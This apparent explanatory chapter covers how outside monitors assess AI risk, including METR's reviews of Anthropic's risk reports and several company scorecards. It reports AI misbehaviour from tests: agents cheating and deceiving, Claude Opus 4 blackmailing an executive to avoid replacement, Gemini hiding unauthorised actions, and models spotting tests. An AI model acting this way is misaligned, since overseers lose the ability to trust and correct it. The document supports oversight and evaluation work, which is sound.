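Measuring what a model can do is only one part of assessing its risk. A model may be able to break into a computer network but never attempt it unasked, or it may attempt it and run into a safeguard. Monitors therefore ask whether a model is able to cause a particular harm, whether it tends to attempt it, and whether anything would stop it. METR calls these means, motive and opportunity. Monitors also have to judge how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use.

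### Ability, tendency and safeguards

For one kind of harm over a fixed period, the three questions fit together as a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(model is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is able to sabotage a company's code, a 2% chance that it would try within a year if able, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would then miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of undetected sabotage that year. If the first figure were close to zero, the other two would hardly matter, so the simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to do the harm. Once a model is clearly able, the argument has to rest on its tendencies and on the safeguards, which are both harder to test. The chance that safeguards fail also depends on the model's ability, because a more capable model may get around safeguards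 that stopped a weaker one.

Monitors rarely have numbers this precise, so METR states its conclusions in terms such as "very low" or "plausible". When the risk is misuse, the intention comes from the user, so the middle question becomes whether the model will comply with a harmful request.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence METR used to assess four large developers in early 2026. To measure ability, METR ran six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, and asked the companies how their own staff used AI agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement or stealth. METR also treated the lack of observed striking abilities as evidence, because a widely used model that had one would probably have left some trace of it.

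To assess agents' tendencies, METR collected incidents from company reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded the user's limits and what it had done to avoid detection. In some runs that had seemed successful, the agent had cheated. Such a run overstates the ability being tested and also shows that the agent will break rules to finish a task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

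METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies and to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. A well-known 2025 experiment helps explain why. Researchers placed models in fictional companies and gave them access to emails saying they were about to be replaced. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the rate does not describe everyday use. The experiment showed that the model could behave this way under pressure, but it did not measure how often customers would create that pressure.

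Good results can also be weak evidence of safety. Several later Anthropic models never attempted blackmail in the original scenario, but Anthropic cautioned that they might already have known about the test. In a follow-up study of other kinds of sabotage, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario and hid it in 11. The researchers warned against ranking models on twenty runs each in scenarios chosen to expose failures. A model with a 10% chance of misbehaving on each run has about a 12% chance of completing twenty runs without misbehaving.

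### How far a test predicts behaviour in use

Several people who design or run evaluations told NPR in September 2026 that they doubted how much their results revealed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results meant much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. When an evaluator moves from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, each step adds new sources of variation to the result.

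Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, added that the answer depends on what people use a model for and who can access it. A test of a chatbot's chemistry knowledge may be adequate for a product used in schools but inadequate for one that a laboratory connects to its equipment. The time available for testing also matters, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

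Models can also recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. This is a more serious problem than noise, which an evaluator can reduce with more runs. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, more runs will only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong answer. Evidence from actual use is less affected, but it arrives later and may come from customers who have already encountered the fault.

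Some tests are flawed because they measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gave the example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refuses every question would score well on a test of refusals but direct no one to help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends checking that a test measures the behaviour that matters, testing long conversations as well as single questions, and comparing automatic graders with human experts. Anthropic also admitted that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change a result.

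None of the researchers who spoke to NPR wanted to abandon evaluation. Stosz said that its results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, and Mallen thought that researchers now had fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. His claim covers only current models and one kind of motive, and current methods probably cannot support broader claims.

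### METR's review of Anthropic's claim about automated research

Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the tests no longer show where the models' limits are. By early 2026, this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously, and for one important claim the company turned to the opinions of its staff.

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The worry is that a model able to do AI research could help build a stronger successor, which would do still more of the research, until abilities grew faster than people could make them safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it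 could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage people's work with catastrophic results. In March 2026, METR also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, but it found some of the supporting claims weak and based its judgement partly on the model's first weeks of public use, which had passed without a major incident.

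The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was much more critical of the evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. Even a unanimous result would not have shown that the risk was very low, because it would have been compatible with a chance of nearly 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

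Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But it objected that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up with only these five, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question and understated the model's abilities, nobody would have asked them to reconsider.

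The survey's wording may have pushed answers the same way. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety framework that brings stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more worried about whether employees could answer accurately, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

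METR also raised two objections to Anthropic's argument. First, Anthropic had not shown that a model would automate AI research before it could automate dangerous work in fields such as biology or computer security. METR thought the claim was probably right, but it wanted an explicit argument and said it lacked the expertise to investigate. Second, Anthropic had treated full automation of AI research as the threshold for danger. METR answered that progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

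METR then gave a separate verdict on each main claim:

| Claim in Anthropic's report | Reasoning | Information supplied | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
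| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

METR could agree with the third claim while doubting the second because it had other evidence. It had made its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and some results of its internal monitoring, which helped but were not conclusive. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

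This result is probably more useful than plain agreement, because Anthropic learned from it that the same method might fail with a stronger model. It also shows the limits of a late review. Months of uneventful public use can reassure people about a model that is already on sale, but that evidence doesn't exist when a company is deciding whether to release it.

### The timetable, the veto and the expected revisions

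Anthropic gave METR the supporting documents on 6 March. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May, nine weeks after receiving the documents. By then the most important model was Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable, and METR noted that neither Anthropic's report nor its own review applied to it. According to a statement by Dario Amodei in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had possessed Mythos-class models since February.

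Under a confidentiality agreement with METR, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information. It also kept a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process. Anthropic did not require any redactions or block publication. METR was always free to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, and CNA reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings in the October embedding terms.

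METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report in response to the first. The original version objected to the statement that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR called this a significant issue. It also raised the minor issue that the report omitted "modest" from its description of the software improvements, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. The updated version omits both points.

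When METR (2026) announced the reviews, it said it expected the public report to change in substance, if not in those exact words. In a differently worded copy of the announcement, METR recommends that readers use the original review. That is good advice, since in the updated version METR credits Anthropic for corrections that had not yet appeared. METR (2026) had also written two reviews in March, one of the sabotage report as published and one of a revised draft. Reviewing a revised draft as well encourages a company to correct its errors and lets the public see what the reviewer asked for, but somebody still has to check whether the company made the changes.

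### The reviews of October and November 2026

In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with less confidence than before because the best tests had saturated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could now demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so.

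METR reviewed two sections of the report anyway. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, and a heading by thezvi summarised it as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. METR had drawn the same distinction between conclusion and evidence in May. The simpler explanation for its repeated agreement is that the risk from these models really was low, but it may also be that a reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation would never reject the company's conclusion. Repeated agreement cannot show which explanation is right.

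On 5 November METR was more critical of the substance. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR had compared the public report's section on automated R&D with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The dispute concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company planned to monitor its internal development closely and make its models much harder to steal. In August Anthropic had said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves) reports that METR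 calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The August statement was true, but few readers would have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

METR published a larger investigation on the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier company document gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

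METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking this possibility.

Staff opinion was again unreliable, this time perhaps in the opposite direction. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and faster individuals do not make a company faster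 by the same amount. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, all the work would take about half the time, so a 12-fold individual gain and a twofold company-wide gain could both be accurate.

Readers could check little of this. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could in return describe its access, disclose that redactions existed and say whether its findings depended on them. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and disclosed that its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. METR could publish its conclusions in November but not most of its reasons, although Anthropic had cut nothing in May, when it held a veto.

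Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason has some merit, because a warning about rapid progress could make the danger worse if it explained how to achieve that progress. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any evidence about the causes of progress, and Anthropic itself decided what to redact.

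The redactions also made the finding hard to dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After he allowed for this, the benchmark scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders cannot weigh Ord's objection against evidence they have not seen. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who expected to cast doubt on the result, checked part of it against public data and was convinced. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had crossed its threshold, given its current pace and what it expected from its next models. This supports METR's conclusion, although a company about to sell shares may benefit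 from telling investors that its research is speeding up.

### The Frontier Risk Report as an assessment of whole companies

Each of these reviews began with a case Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, METR gathered the evidence and built the argument itself. The report was an entity-based assessment, which examines a whole company's risks and practices instead of a single model. A review tied to a public release would come too late to prevent any harm that unreleased models caused inside the company, and would provide little information about how staff supervised them.

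The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to internal models and confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

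The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluations for approval. It notified the companies by sending them a draft one week before the planned publication date, and made minor corrections and additions after their comments.

METR acknowledged that any company could have left the pilot silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its confidential information. All four named companies stayed, but a company with embarrassing results could have withdrawn without readers knowing that it had taken part. Readers of any report produced on these terms therefore cannot assume that the companies in it are typical, or even that they are all the companies METR examined.

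Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note in the text. METR stated that none of the information redacted without a note was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take its word for this, as they did in November, when METR told them that the missing material mattered a great deal.

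The need for good relations also affected the content. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. An editor might have cut some of those claims for accuracy anyway. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public learned about a risk across four companies but could not tell whether one was much worse than the others.

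METR stood by its conclusions despite these concessions and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. It published the report on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended, and warned that the risk was likely to grow substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

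## How scorecards grade companies and check their promises

A scorecard publisher grades several companies on the same indicators so that anyone can compare them, whereas METR tried not to invite comparisons when it assessed four companies together. The publisher works mostly from public documents, so it doesn't need anyone's consent and can grade companies that have never let in an evaluator. But it learns much less about each company than METR did.

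### From documents to grades

Nobody can measure a company's safety or openness directly, so a scorecard's publisher first breaks it down into indicators, narrow questions that evidence can answer. In Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the indicators had to be concrete, specific and decidable. One was whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Two people who read the same documents will probably agree on that, but they might disagree about whether the developer is "open".

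The publisher then gathers evidence, such as company policies, technical reports, test results and news stories, and may send companies a survey to fill the gaps. Scorers grade each company, and the publisher combines the grades using weights that set how much each indicator counts. Some publishers let companies comment on draft scores. The 2023 transparency index sent its scores to all ten companies and let them object before publication. This catches mistakes and lets companies point to documents the scorers missed.

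### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The best-known scorecard on AI safety comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that also campaigns for regulation. FLI published the fourth edition in July 2026 and says it aims to put reputational pressure on companies whose competitive incentives may favour profit over safety. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI staff chose nine companies based on their position on a public model leaderboard, their continued investment in frontier systems and their region. At least one company had to come from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

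The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment has six indicators on how a company tests its current models, including whether outsiders test them before release.
- Current harms has nine, which cover safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks has four, on how a company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks.
- Existential safety has four, on plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
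- Governance and accountability has four, three of them about whistleblowers.
- Information sharing has ten, from the publication of a model's hidden instructions to the company's lobbying on safety laws.

FLI collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Some of the evidence came from other monitors. The nonprofit SaferAI supplied the indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind them, and a project called AI Lab Watch supplied much of the list of safety research. If FLI and SaferAI reach similar verdicts on a safety framework, those verdicts are therefore not fully independent.

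Seven outside experts graded the companies as volunteers. Each gave every company a letter from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise, using an absolute standard rather than comparing the companies with each other. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. Companies could influence the result through the survey, but FLI describes no step that lets them dispute a draft grade.

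| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) | D |
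| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) | not graded |

Six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, and none did well. Reviewers found no credible plan for controlling much more capable systems, even at the three leading companies. Those three earned higher grades for their research and their support for outside researchers. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause development.

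Some findings concern outside monitoring itself. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and some evaluators took payment from the developers they tested. No company had run a human uplift trial, an experiment measuring how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship model that FLI assessed. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, and it admitted that staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

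The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies, also with seven reviewers and six domains. The number of companies had risen to eight by December 2025, and the addition of Mistral brought it to nine. Participation has also grown. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, said there was initially little or no interest in the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond. Half a year later, Meta responded but xAI did not.

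Changes in the grades are harder to interpret. Between winter and summer, Meta's grade rose while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. But FLI also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators are in the current harms domain, where reviewers gave xAI a failing grade over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children. A lower grade may therefore mean that a company behaved worse, that reviewers assessed something new, or both.

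### Anthropic's average, recalculated

FLI converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. Anthropic's six published domain grades, in the order of the table, average as follows:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. It probably differs because FLI averaged the exact domain scores, whereas a reader has only the letters. If FLI rounds each domain score down to the nearest letter, a C+ can mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's exact average could then be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes 2.66.

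The other scores support this explanation. All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the printed letters, as expected if FLI always rounded down. FLI also printed Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, although it is much closer to a B-. But FLI calls the numbers "grade boundaries" without stating a rounding rule, and it publishes neither the exact domain scores nor the individual reviewers' grades. The stated method explains why a calculation from letters would be inexact, but readers cannot use it to confirm the 2.66.

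The rounding method affects the headlines. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have received a B-, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed. FLI's report is inconsistent about OpenAI, whose 2.28 appears as a C in the table and as a C+ in the discussion of results. Scores calculated from the printed letters would also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, while the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. Only the large gaps, such as the one between the top three companies and the bottom five, are worth readers' attention.

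### Reviewers' discretion and companies' paperwork

FLI sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer of current harms might give the most weight to benchmark results and another to deaths that families attribute to chatbots. FLI defends this as a way to use expert judgement, but concedes that it conflicts with consistency across reviewers and domains. Keeping individual grades confidential makes the problem worse. A B, a C and a D produce the same average as three Cs, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed.

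Anthropic's first place probably did not depend on discretion. Its letter grade in each of the six domains is at least as good as every other company's, though OpenAI was slightly ahead on risk assessment before rounding, so almost any weighting of the domains would leave Anthropic first. The order below first place is less certain.

A more serious objection is that scorecards reward documents over conduct. A company that writes a thorough policy and ignores it may do better than one that takes precautions and publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute accepts much of this, saying that companies control what they disclose, that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It left some important practices out of its scorecard, such as spending to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

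FLI partly addresses this problem by using evidence that companies did not choose to publish, including lawsuits and investigative journalism. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Such evidence can correct a flattering document only if a journalist, court or employee has already exposed the conduct.

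Reviewers can also be too harsh. One wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Less than a month before FLI stopped collecting evidence, METR had published a critical review of Anthropic's claim about automated research. Anthropic held a veto over that review, so one can reasonably say it was not an independent audit. "Minimal" is harder to defend, because METR had also reviewed the company's sabotage reports.

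Judging companies by their documents may disadvantage Chinese developers, who face more binding rules at home and make fewer voluntary promises. FLI therefore gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese law, covering rules on security assessments before deployment and on the labelling of AI content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for operating under these rules but still wanted safety frameworks from the companies themselves.

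Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the approach penalises open models. It publishes its weights, so business customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can inspect the models. The complaint has some merit for an indicator on whether users can remove safeguards by retraining a model, since a developer can hardly prevent this after releasing the weights. But openness does not explain why Mistral failed on safety frameworks. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish a framework, and FLI found none.

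### A scorecard from a campaigning organisation

FLI wants binding regulation and says so when it announces the grades. When it released the winter 2025 edition, Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants", according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which Cumming (2025) wrote for the institute. In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios noted that several reviewers were prominent researchers and advocates who share FLI's concerns, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation.

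FLI's campaign is also part of its scoring. One indicator under information sharing records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and another records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. According to Kulp, FLI had recruited public figures to sign that statement, including Prince Harry and the former Trump aide Steve Bannon. A company can reasonably oppose such a ban and still run careful safety tests.

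The effect on the scores is probably small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, these two would account for one-thirtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.14 points on a scale that goes up to 4.3. That is too little to close the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could easily explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey.

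FLI replies that it left all the scoring to reviewers selected for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It says its staff applied the same search rules to every company, and it publishes the evidence sheets that the reviewers used. These steps are a good answer to the suspicion that FLI might adjust grades to suit its campaign. They are a weaker answer to concerns about the choice of questions and reviewers, which FLI made itself, and it acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Tegmark told Axios that the response to the survey shows that companies care, but a company may also answer simply because it would lose credit on one indicator if it refused.

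### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities designed a scorecard that leaves less to the reviewer's judgment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions on the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

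The index measures what a company discloses, not whether it behaves well. A developer earns the point for energy use by publishing the figure, however large it is. This limits the objection about documents, because documents are what the index claims to measure. But a high score is not evidence of a safe model. Several indicators also help other monitors. One records whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith, the issue that the safe-harbour proposal addresses.

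The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asked each to submit a report on its own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, it compiled the evidence itself. AI agents helped find documents, and a member of the team checked everything they retrieved. The researchers then discussed the results with companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more. The process took a year.

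The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models were used and what effects they had. They often published safety evaluations, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

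A company can publish a model's weights and still reveal little about how it built the model. The five developers of open models scored above average as a group, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs scored so high. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. Wan and colleagues conclude that progress has reversed, and some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. But the drop of about 17 points also reflects changes in the index, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much more secretive companies became. The team rewrote the indicators, scored several companies for the first time, and set stricter standards for some disclosures, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation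 Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 rise is similarly hard to interpret, because the team began asking companies for reports that year.

Yes-or-no questions reduce the scorer's discretion, but someone still has to choose the hundred questions and decide how to weight them. With equal weights, a question about the water used in training counts as much as one about evaluating a model's risks. Effort also affects the scores, as companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. The researchers acknowledge this, but they probably don't regard the extra effort as cheating, since they want companies to disclose more.

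University researchers do not campaign as FLI does, but they can have ties to the companies they grade. Kevin Klyman, one of the leading contributors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says that it finalised all scores before he joined, that he had no further involvement, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Disclosing such ties helps readers judge the scores.

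### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The transparency index and FLI's index both use standards that the publisher chose. A company can reject those standards more easily than it can reject its own promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined the original fifteen in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text.

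They then searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Since roughly half the final answers were yes, random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, so the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as to "protect children", which don't specify how much a company has to do.

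The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

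Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in the abstract and 23% in a table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed at 0% in the text and 100% in the table. With either figure, most companies published no evidence that they had kept this promise. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal the weights.

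Some companies earned points without doing anything, because those that made no audio or image models received full marks on the commitment to watermark such content. That commitment's four indicators are worth 13.3% of the total, the same as Apple's overall score. All 16 companies also earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them, to keep the standard consistent.

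The objection about documents applies most strongly here, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They reply that the rule is fair, since every company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They also point out that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company may have kept a promise without leaving public evidence. A zero therefore means they did not find enough evidence, and a one means the company documented something relevant. Neither score shows whether the company would have acted differently without the commitment.

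A company's standing can change greatly depending on which questions a scorecard includes. IBM scored 95 for transparency but only 53.3% on the White House commitments. OpenAI came first on the commitments and second in FLI's index, but second to last for transparency among the six companies that the Stanford-led team had assessed in all three editions. None of these rankings alone can show whether a company is "safe", but readers can use them to find specific gaps, such as a missing safety framework or an undisclosed test method.

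Wang and colleagues want governments to make future commitments easier to check. They say each promise should state its goal and what evidence would be sufficient, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and require a public report, for example six months after signing. Anthropic already maintains a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. The White House accord of September 2026 only partly meets these recommendations, because a future scorer may be able to confirm that an audit took place without learning what it found.

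## How incidents and flaws are investigated and made public

Scorecards mostly grade what companies have written down, and evaluations cover only what their designers thought to try. People find other problems while using a model, or when a test goes wrong and the model does something nobody planned. A problem may be a flaw, which is a weakness that could lead to harm, or an incident, in which harm happened or nearly happened. Whoever finds it has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing and how much to publish.

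### From discovery to publication

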